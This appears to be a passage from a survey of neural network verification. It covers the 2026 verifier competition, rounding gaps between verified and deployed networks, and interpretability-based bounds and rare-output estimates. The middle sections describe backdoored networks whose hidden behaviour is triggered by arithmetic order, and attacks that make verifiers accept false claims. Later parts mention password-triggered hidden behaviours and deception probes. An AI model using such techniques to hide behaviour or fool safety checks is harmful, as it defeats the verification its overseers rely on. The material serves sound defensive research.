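The competition for neural network verifiers is the best public measure of what these methods can do. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 claims about 467 networks, up from 16 benchmarks in Kaulen and colleagues' report on 2025. Each benchmark's proposers set the time limit for each claim, often a minute or two.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 claims (94 percent), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 92 percent, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT settled just under 80 percent each. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds without splitting, settled 46 percent, which gives an idea of how much branch and bound contributes.

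The 94 percent flatters the winner slightly. Nearly a third of the claims come from a single benchmark with a network of about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. It settled 91 percent of the rest. The figure also depends on which problems people submit, and some proposers remove the easy ones beforehand. The results vary a great deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Claims | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
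|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters doesn't determine whether a verifier can prove a claim. The VGG-16 network is about 1,800 times as large as the bigger of the two transformers, yet the winner proved every claim about it. Some of those claims let only a single pixel vary, so most neurons stay on or stay off throughout D and need no splitting. Another benchmark uses a program called Relusplitter to increase the number of neurons that can switch on or off within D, without changing the function the network computes. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 claims in that set, but PyRAT dropped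 to 78 percent.

An incorrect result loses as many points as 15 correct ones earn, which sharply lowered some scores in 2026. NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for settling 89 percent of the largest benchmark but lost 12,900 for 86 incorrect results there. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result. Agate had 955 because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it submitted, so most of these were failed attempts to disprove a property, not false claims that one held. α,β-CROWN had one, in SoundnessBench, a set that its own team designed to catch faulty verifiers.

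The competition found no wrong answers from Vibecheck, which is surprising because Bak, of the collision study described earlier, and a colleague built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. This result, over a few thousand claims, is some evidence that the program is sound, but the competition can miss a false "yes". Certificates would settle the question regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

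Two further results show why a "yes" in the competition needs careful reading. SobolBox samples the network, searches for its highest and lowest outputs, and answers "yes" if no outputs within the range it finds would violate the property. Its author calls these answers unsound, yet SobolBox earned full marks on two benchmarks. In a set of 50 claims about cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and refuted 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. At least one claim therefore received both a proof and a counterexample, yet no tool lost points. Presumably the counterexample violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. Under the 2026 rules, such a counterexample earns full marks but doesn't count against a proof, because rounding could explain the difference.

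### Robust images, aircraft and controllers

Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. One network that sorts small photographs into ten classes labels 83.5 percent of its test images correctly. For 66 percent of the images, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the label is right and stays right when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. It reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on about 7 percent, which leaves roughly 11 percent with a counterexample. A wider version of the network labelled more images correctly (85.4 percent), but the share with a proof fell to 60 percent and the timeouts doubled. When the permitted change rose to 8 steps, a network trained to withstand changes of that size got only 57 percent of the labels right, with proofs for 35 percent.

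These networks were specially trained to make proofs easier, but the guarantee still covers only tiny changes to particular test images. It doesn't cover a new photograph or the same object from another angle.

Some of the original checks on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks took days, and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Many took only about two seconds. The properties are still the ones from 2017, though, and proving them doesn't rule out collisions.

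A controller needs a guarantee about what happens over time. One way is to pass a whole set of possible states through the controller and the equations of motion, and repeat this for every step. Each step overestimates the states the system can reach, so the sets tend to grow until they are useless. The other way is to prove a property of a single step that covers any number of steps. The designer looks for a function V, called a Lyapunov function, that assigns a number to each state. The verifier then proves that V falls at every step from every state in a region where V is below some limit c. The system can never leave that region, because V would have to rise. With slightly stronger conditions, it also settles at its target.

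The 2026 competition included 80 claims of this kind about a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 and refuted 12. To keep the problem within reach of the tools, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore apply to the imitation, and a guarantee about the drone itself would also require a bound on how much the two differ. A related benchmark requires proofs over the entire range of states for control tasks with two to six state variables. The best tools settled all 12 of its claims, proving six and refuting six with counterexamples.

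### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and they use nonlinear functions other than the ReLU, so straight lines fit less tightly. The transformers in the competition are tiny image classifiers with two or three layers. Their designers replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify, and the networks label only about 60 percent of images correctly. The claims cover changes of at most one step out of 255 in each colour value.

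The tool ACT reported proving all 200 claims in one benchmark set, where α,β-CROWN proved 123. These results have been neither confirmed nor refuted. They could be a real advance, but the set's proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because they removed the images for which an attack succeeded. ACT also proved only 1 of the 50 true claims on the logic puzzles and gave ten incorrect results elsewhere.

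For a language model, the set D can be too large to check prompt by prompt. One might want a property to hold for every prompt up to a certain length, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try them all. It concludes that practical verification needs sets of prompts with a structure that a proof can exploit, such as all strings that match a given pattern.

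A popular alternative is to cover a sentence and its paraphrases with a continuous region. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the verifier checks a region that contains the embeddings of all the chosen synonyms. The largest benchmark of the 2026 competition uses a similar method for whole sentences. Half of it tests whether a chatbot recognises that a user is asking if it is human, and the other half concerns medical questions. An existing language model turns each sentence into numbers, a small network classifies them, and the verifier checks a box around the paraphrases of one sentence. Of the 1,080 claims, 418 were true and 662 were false.

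Both numbers should be interpreted with caution, because a counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence, and a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof also covers only the small network, so the much larger model that produces the embeddings is part of the trusted computing base.

In 2026, researchers began to prove properties of parts of a real language model, GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters in its smallest version. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on attention in GPT-2's first two layers for five text samples. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) covers every layer, but it bounds only how far a simpler stand-in for each layer, built to help people interpret that layer, can differ from the original. Neither paper proves a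 limit on what GPT-2 will write.

Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Bounds that pass through many layers become too loose to be useful, so Ladner and Althoff build the input set for each layer separately, from samples. They propose to combine the separate proofs into one about the whole model, which works if the proved output range of each layer lies inside the range that the next layer's proof assumes. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, the sets they can handle are still about five times too small.

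Even better tools couldn't prove some properties, because the networks don't have them. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word in 21 percent of cases. No sound verifier can prove the model robust in those cases, and it isn't clear that the model should be robust there, since a different word can reasonably lead to a different continuation.

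Dolcetti and colleagues note that current language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, roughly a thousand or more times as many as GPT-2. Developers also update these models often, and a proof about one set of weights does not apply to the next.

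## Why the deployed network can differ from the verified one

Even if the weights never change, a proof about a network may not apply to the program that runs it. Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but computers round. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish the theoretical network f(x; θ), which gives the exact result for input x and weights θ, from the deployed network r(x; θ, E), which computes the same formula in an environment E. The environment includes the number format, chip, software libraries and order of operations.

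### The order of additions

In exact arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 1 whatever the order of the terms. Double precision, the common 64-bit format, keeps 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) it can represent only every second whole number. A computer working from left to right can therefore round 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ and get 0. If it computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead, it rounds nothing and gets 1. The result also depends on the number format. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision (32 bits) and 1 in double precision.

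Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but most of their additions introduce a small rounding error, and a single neuron may add up thousands of products. A simple program adds them one after another, while a graphics processor divides them among many parallel threads and then combines the partial sums. How it divides them depends on the chip, the library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). If the threads add their results to a shared total as they finish, the order also depends on timing, so the same input can give slightly different outputs on two runs. *TAO* (2025) identifies another source of variation, kernel fusion, in which software merges several operations into one.

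Because of this variation, Szász and colleagues write r(x; θ, E) for the set of all outputs that can occur. The theoretical claim is that f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every x in D. The deployed claim is that z ≥ 0 for every x in D that the machine can represent and every z in r(x; θ, E). A verifier is theoretically sound if it never accepts a false theoretical claim, and practically sound if it never accepts a false deployed claim.

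### Why correct bounds on f can miss r

Some verifiers account for their own rounding. At each addition, they round the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact result lies between the two. The deployed program's result also lies between them if the program uses the same number format and adds in the same order. This is because the program's numbers stay inside the verifier's intervals at every step, and rounding can't push their sum outside the widened interval.

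Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier's bounds can exclude the deployed network's output when the two add numbers in different orders. For example, a verifier that computes (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gets exactly 2⁵³ + 2 without rounding, so its lower and upper bounds both equal that number. A program that starts with 2⁵³ and adds 1 twice can lose both ones to rounding and end at 2⁵³, below the verifier's lower bound, even though that bound is correct for f. Linear relaxation doesn't help, because for a sum of constants it reduces to the same interval calculation. Szász and colleagues give a similar counterexample for zonotopes.

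A verifier could check only the order of addition that gives the lowest result if it could find that order. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard in general.

They also tested real verifiers. They started from a small network that reads handwritten digits and built five altered versions, each with a hidden part that reacts to the machine's arithmetic rather than the image. An altered network labels 98.11 percent of the test images correctly in some environments but only 0.11 percent in others, where it is designed to give wrong labels. For one version, changing the batch size from one to ten on the same graphics processor was enough to switch between these behaviors.

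Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on 100 test images per network. Each network misbehaves under some number format or order of additions, so a practically sound verifier should not have proved any of the images robust.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that accepted false claims |
|---|---|
| Number format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest version | 0 of 10 |
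| Order of additions, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

The easiest version is a weak test because even the theoretical network f misbehaves, so a verifier that bounds f correctly has to reject it. In the two harder versions, f behaves well, so a verifier can prove a claim that is true of f but false of r. Szász and colleagues say the four correct responses to the middle version were due to luck. However, none of the eight environments they tried triggered the hardest version, which produces wrong labels only under an order of additions that a machine could use but that they did not observe.

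### Two earlier attacks

The altered networks would have to come from a dishonest supplier, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already made a verifier give a wrong result for networks that nobody had tampered with. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the question into a mixed-integer program and passes it to a commercial solver, Gurobi. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no permitted change would alter its label. Then they found the permitted change that brought the image closest to losing its label, and made tiny random adjustments until rounding error changed the label. This produced a counterexample to the robustness that MIPVerify had supposedly proved.

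Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the network's layers, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations. A fast graphics-processor method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. They also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on the handwritten digits. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove such a close result. The loose bounds accidentally provided a safety margin, but Jia and Rinard still got a false certification from CROWN when they could design the network themselves.

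In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues designed a network that caused numerical errors in MIPVerify's solver, so the verifier accepted false claims. When Szász and colleagues repeated this attack on several verifiers, it misled MIPVerify and two others that rely on optimization, but not DeepPoly or DeepZ, which only propagate bounds. A more careful solver would stop this attack, but not the ones Szász and colleagues designed, which work even when the verifier's arithmetic is perfect.

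### Bugs in the verifier

A programming mistake can make a verifier's bounds wrong by any amount, even without rounding errors. The competition's test for such mistakes grew out of *SoundnessBench*, in which Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to give the wrong label at chosen points and the right label elsewhere in the permitted region. They then ran strong automated attacks and discarded every chosen point in a region where an attack found a counterexample. That left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and a verifier that answers "yes" for a region containing one has falsely accepted the network.

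| Verifier | False claims accepted | False claims tested |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

The last two were tested on fewer claims because they did not support the transformer networks.

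α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling, a layer that slides a small window across an image and outputs the average inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When the windows overlapped, it computed wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected a fault in the connection to Gurobi but did not find the exact cause.

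A shared library also weakens the competition's main safeguard, comparing different tools' answers. If two tools use the same faulty code, their agreement is not independent evidence. Comparison also fails when only one tool can settle a claim. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every claim in a set about vision transformers, and no other tool could refute any of them. The organisers later learned that these results were unsound.

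All ten of α,β-CROWN's false acceptances came from two networks with average pooling, so 10 out of 206 is not its general rate of false acceptance. The risk was high for users whose pooling layers had overlapping windows, and this bug did not affect users whose networks had no such layer. The clean results for PyRAT and the newer Marabou likewise cover only the kinds of layer in the test.

Even a counterexample may hold on one machine but not on another. The organisers of the 2026 competition checked each counterexample by running the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but cannot settle borderline cases for every implementation.

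### Verifying the deployed arithmetic

An engineer can close the gap between f and r with a margin. If rounding can change an output by at most b, a proof that f(x; θ) ≥ b also proves that no deployed output falls below zero. The difficulty is to find a b that holds for every order the machine might use. For plain sums there is a standard result. When a computer adds n numbers and rounds to nearest, the error is at most

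(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + ... + |xₙ|)

whatever the order, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. For the numbers 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³, this gives just over 4, while the actual error is at most 1. The bound is loose, but a verifier that uses it doesn't have to search for the worst order.

More results are then inconclusive, because the verifier can no longer prove a claim with a margin smaller than b. The bound also has to match the program. Jia and Rinard point out that some fast algorithms don't compute a layer as a plain sum, and that a chip with a less precise number format needs a different analysis. They recommend specifying which implementations a sound verifier's results cover. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) belongs to this line of research.

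Verifying a network for pixel changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999 is not enough to account for rounding errors. Jia and Rinard reject such guessed margins because a network's designer can scale up the effect of these errors.

### Fixing the order of operations

If the deployed program always adds in the same order, a verifier can use that order too, and its bounds will then cover r. This is the most direct remedy, and Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind. Determinism alone is not enough, because a program that gives the same answer every time may still add in a different order from the verifier. The proof must also use the program's number format and rounding rules, and a new library version or batch size may require a new proof.

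Deterministic inference also slows the system, because the processor can no longer combine results in whatever order is fastest. *TAO* calls the performance loss and engineering effort "non-trivial" but gives no general figure. Its own method accepts small differences between machines and checks that each operation's result falls within a tolerance. This helps detect wrongly executed computations, but it does not prove that the network has a safety property. Some of the tolerances also come from measured errors rather than proven limits.

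A conditional guarantee also assumes a particular execution environment, so the manufacturer would have to list the chip, number format, library versions and batch size alongside the weights. Hardware attestation can provide evidence that a machine has loaded the listed software.

### Whole numbers instead of rounded ones

Another option is to quantize the network, restricting its weights and intermediate values to coarse steps. A computer can then use whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of additions doesn't affect the result as long as no total is too large for the number format.

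Jia and Rinard describe a version that still runs on ordinary floating-point hardware. If every intermediate value is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. Rounding each computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ therefore recovers the exact sum whenever s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible floating-point error. For example, if s₀ and s₁ are both 0.1, the exact sums are multiples of 0.01, and the method works if the errors stay below 0.005.

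Coarser numbers can make the network less accurate, and the proof has to be about the quantized network, not the original.

### Certificates checked in exact arithmetic

A certificate checker can use exact fractions, so the solver's rounding doesn't matter. If the solver's weights are slightly off, terms that should cancel may leave a remainder such as 0.000001x, and the checker can bound that remainder from the known range of x. Such a checker would also have caught the average-pooling bug, provided its own description of the layer was correct.

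Even a correct certificate about the verified network f does not by itself prove anything about the deployed network r. Exact verification would match the deployed network only if that network also ran in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered this. A practical approach is to combine a certificate that f stays above b with a separate proof that rounding never changes the output by more than b. The certificate protects against mistakes in the verifier, and the second proof accounts for the difference between the two networks.

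### Networks that nobody has tampered with

For an ordinary network in single precision, rounding should rarely turn a true claim about f into a false one about r. Jia and Rinard's random adjustments always succeeded when the correct label led by less than about 0.0000008 on the implementation they were attacking, and the largest lead they overcame was 0.00032. Jia and Rinard had darkened the images to make these leads small. If the smallest leads of certified images were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one image in a million would fall below 0.0000008 and about three in 10,000 below 0.00032. An error would also require someone to submit the right altered version of such an image. For such a network, a false "yes" is probably more likely to come from a bug in the verifier than from rounding.

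The risk is higher if an attacker can choose the inputs and search for near ties, as Jia and Rinard did. Less precise number formats also raise the risk. Many AI chips use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits, whose rounding errors are about 65,000 times as large as those of single precision. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 − 256 can give 0. Chips often add up the products in a more precise format, which reduces the problem, but a proof that leaves out the format can't establish that the remaining error is small enough.

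## Using interpretability to support a proof or an estimate

Standard verifiers bound a network's output from its weights and layers, without using any explanation of what the network has learned to do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to provide that explanation by reverse-engineering a trained network to find the steps by which it turns an input into an answer. A good explanation can make a proof much shorter. If a proof isn't feasible, the explanation can support an estimate of how often the network fails. If an estimate isn't feasible either, the explanation is still evidence for or against a safety claim.

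### A proof that uses the mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks gave the right answer on 99.92 percent of inputs on average. For each network, the researchers wanted to prove that its accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number b.

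The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. If an input is four numbers with 64 possible values each, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, few enough for a computer to check. With eight numbers, there would be 64⁸, or about 281 trillion. Gross and colleagues found this proof feasible only for sequences of up to four numbers.

The networks use a simple method. A transformer's attention layer gives each item in the input a weight. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and the network then copies whatever it attends to. If the input is 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets about 53 percent of the weight, and the network outputs 40 by a narrow margin. If the other three numbers are 30, the 40 gets practically all the weight. The copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four numbers are that small,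 which happens in roughly 0.01 percent of inputs.

One proof uses only part of this account. Attention averages the contributions of the numbers it reads. In the input 12, 50, 33, 20, a mixture of 12 and 33 therefore can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. So the proof checks simpler inputs, such as 12, 50, 12, 20 and 33, 50, 33, 20, which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the mixed input right. The proof has to consider at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers, each in a few arrangements. With eight numbers instead of four, the proof would need about four times as much computation, while brute force would have to check almost 17 million times as many inputs.

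Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies in all. The other hundred avoid considering three numbers together, and need the full account of the mechanism to get a useful result. Five of the 102 show the trade between cost and strength:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
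| Two at a time, with a correction for shared terms | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without that correction | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with a crude approximation of one component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The correction for shared terms addresses the same problem that makes interval propagation loose. Suppose one part of a network contributes y and another contributes z − y, where y is 0 or 10 and z lies between 0 and 1. The lowest values of the two parts are 0 and −10, so adding them gives a lower bound of −10. The true minimum is 0, because the two y terms cancel. If the proof first moves the average effect of y from the second part to the first, it gets 0. This step requires knowing that y matters much more than z in the second part, and here that knowledge came from interpretability.

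Nobody has to trust the interpretation, because each strategy comes with a mathematical argument that its result is a valid lower bound for any network of this design, whatever mechanism the network uses. If the researchers have misunderstood the mechanism, the bound will be low, perhaps close to zero. A mistaken interpretation therefore makes the result inconclusive rather than causing a false acceptance, provided that the argument and the program that computes the bound are correct. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a proof that needs little computation. The 151 networks fit this pattern, because the proofs that ignored every factor except the size of the number gave tighter bounds for networks where size accounted for more of the attention.

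Even 95.3 percent is weak for a safety claim. It allows for failures on almost 790,000 inputs, while an average network actually fails on about 13,000. It is also an average over all inputs, so it can't rule out a failure on a particular input that matters.

The gap between the bound and the true value comes mostly from small terms that the interpretation doesn't explain. A proof has to assume that they combine in the worst way. Ten thousand unexplained terms of size 0.001 could add up to 10 if they all had the same sign, whereas terms with random signs typically add up to about 0.1. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they separately simplified each matrix behind the attention weights. The combined simplification had a small error, but the worst case they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation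 of why such errors cancel. That is a serious obstacle for larger networks, since the problem already arose in networks that had only one layer and lacked the components that make up much of an ordinary language model. Gross and colleagues suggest that it might help to reason about the typical case instead of the worst one.

### Estimates that presume independence

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, has tried to develop this kind of reasoning. Mathematicians who know the probabilities of A and B, but nothing about how the two are related, naturally guess that the probability of both is the product. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call this the presumption of independence and treat it as a default that a later argument can overturn.

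The main example concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, which is 1 in 13.8 when N is one million. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability 1 in 191, giving about 5,200 pairs below one million. But the two events are related. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, all the known corrections of this sort raise the estimate by about 30 percent, to 6,900. The true count is 8,169, and most of the remaining gap arises because smaller numbers are prime more often than 1 in 13.8.

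The same calculation for x and x + 1 also predicts about 5,200 pairs of primes. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. Nothing in the calculation reveals this error. Christiano and colleagues point out that the same reasoning would assign probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. These probabilities account for chance, but not for the possibility that someone later notices a connection between the two numbers.

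They would like a program, a heuristic estimator, that does for such arguments what a proof checker does for proofs. It would always give a best guess and revise it with each new argument, whereas a proof checker gives no result until it gets a valid proof. They list six properties the estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and know of no estimator that has them all. They also don't expect every valid argument to improve the estimate. This is a weakness for safety claims, because a developer could push the estimate in a convenient direction by choosing which valid arguments to submit.

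*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes how an estimate should change as the estimator receives new arguments. Suppose the quantity is the sum of twenty unknown digits. Guessing 4.5 for each digit gives an estimate of 90, and an argument that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5. The estimator's best guess of its estimate after the next digit should then also be 90.5, because if it could predict that the next argument would lower the estimate, it should already have lowered it.

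The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example that shows how much this could gain for AI safety and how it could go wrong. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate that probability directly, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities.

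The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three true, the probability is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, and three million test runs would almost certainly not include the trigger. An engineer who is only 99 percent sure of the independence has to include that doubt in her figure. If she is wrong, the probability is still at most one in a million, because the three conditions can't all hold more often than any one of them does. Her overall figure is then about 1 percent of one in a million, or 10⁻⁸, which is ten billion times the original estimate.

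The center's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation that lets a program estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling could in the same time. The explanation is no longer than the network itself, but people wouldn't need to understand it and might find it as incomprehensible as the weights. The estimate has to follow from the network's structure, although the center has no formal definition of that requirement. Suppose an argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the program then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. The program should correct its estimate for only those hundred inputs and return 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, whereas a statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1. If the network in fact always outputs 1, the program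 gets this right only after somebody supplies the reason, and until then it may assign a tiny probability to an output that always occurs.

### How often a language model produces a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this general idea into a measurable task. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random input text. For each combination, they picked 256 tokens that the model ranks first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They then tested how well different methods could estimate these probabilities with 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to usually produce the token even once. To check the estimates, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each type.

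Two of the four methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from an altered distribution in which the token is common, then give each input that produces the token a smaller weight to correct for this. If one in ten of the sampled inputs produces the token, and each of those is a million times as likely under the altered distribution as under the original, the estimate is 0.1 divided by a million, or 10⁻⁷. One method alters each position in the text separately, while the other lets positions interact and did better on the larger models.

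The remaining two methods record the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a token, and extrapolate from them without searching for an input that produces the target token. The more sophisticated method splits each recorded activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, turning 65,536 recordings into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. This pairing is valid only if the two parts are independent. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the target token's lead over its competitors.

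Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by the method that recombines activations. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Wu and Hilton still consider the activation methods important because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a given output. Treating a 256-bit hash as random still gives a sensible estimate of the probability of a given output, 2⁻²⁵⁶. A model with a hidden behaviour that only a secret password unlocks would pose a similar difficulty.

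Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and found that the ranking depends on how one scores errors. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. Wu and Hilton had removed these zeros by adjusting each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but nobody knows the true probabilities outside an experiment. A false zero is the worst possible error for a safety claim and has the same effect as a false acceptance.

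The recombination method tends to overestimate instead, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to its independence assumption. The method makes the two parts of the activation uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still be related at their extremes, which is where rare outputs come from. Their own method breaks the rare event into stages and multiplies the stages' probabilities. For example, a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine stages that each have a probability of one in ten, which is easy to estimate. At all three model sizes, this method had a smaller error than recombination on a logarithmic scale that treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Recombination did better on a score that penalizes underestimates much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their method also makes an independence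 assumption, in its model of typical activations, and that it badly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens as a result.

The Alignment Research Center has meanwhile gone back to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies basic layered networks with random weights. Its algorithm starts with the average and spread of the inputs and computes how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. It can also track finer features of the distribution. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it matched the accuracy of sampling while using up to a hundred times less computation.

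The algorithm's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30 percent. With that much computation, sampling would almost always produce no such event. This is the best result so far for the idea that structure can replace sampling, but it applies to untrained networks. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling at this width. Wu and colleagues expect that handling trained networks will require information about how training shaped the weights, and they leave that problem open.

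### Using internals to find failures faster

For chat models of a more practical size, interpretability has so far been most useful as an aid to sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) first shows how much an ordinary test can miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, an automated judge found harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

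Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model. They took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless examples and used it to shift the model's activations in the harmful direction as it wrote answers. Then they sampled from the unsafe version and reweighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

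As with the compact proofs, the account of the model's internals only guides the search. The reweighted estimate is correct on average even if the "harmful direction" is a crude simplification, as long as the unsafe version can produce every answer that the original can. But a poor direction makes the estimate less accurate. If the unsafe version rarely gives the kind of harmful answer that the original gives, a few hundred samples will probably contain none of them, and the estimate will be too low. The judge's mistakes also affect the estimate.

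Each of these probabilities applies to a single request, and Angell and colleagues found that a harmless rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude. Drawing conclusions about a deployed model requires extrapolating from tested requests to future ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this with extreme value statistics, assuming that the tested requests resemble the ones users will send.

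### Probes and audits as evidence

Developers also use interpretability without calculating any bound or probability of failure. The most common tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect something, such as deception, from a model's activations. An auditor may also search the activations for signs of an aim that isn't apparent from the model's answers.

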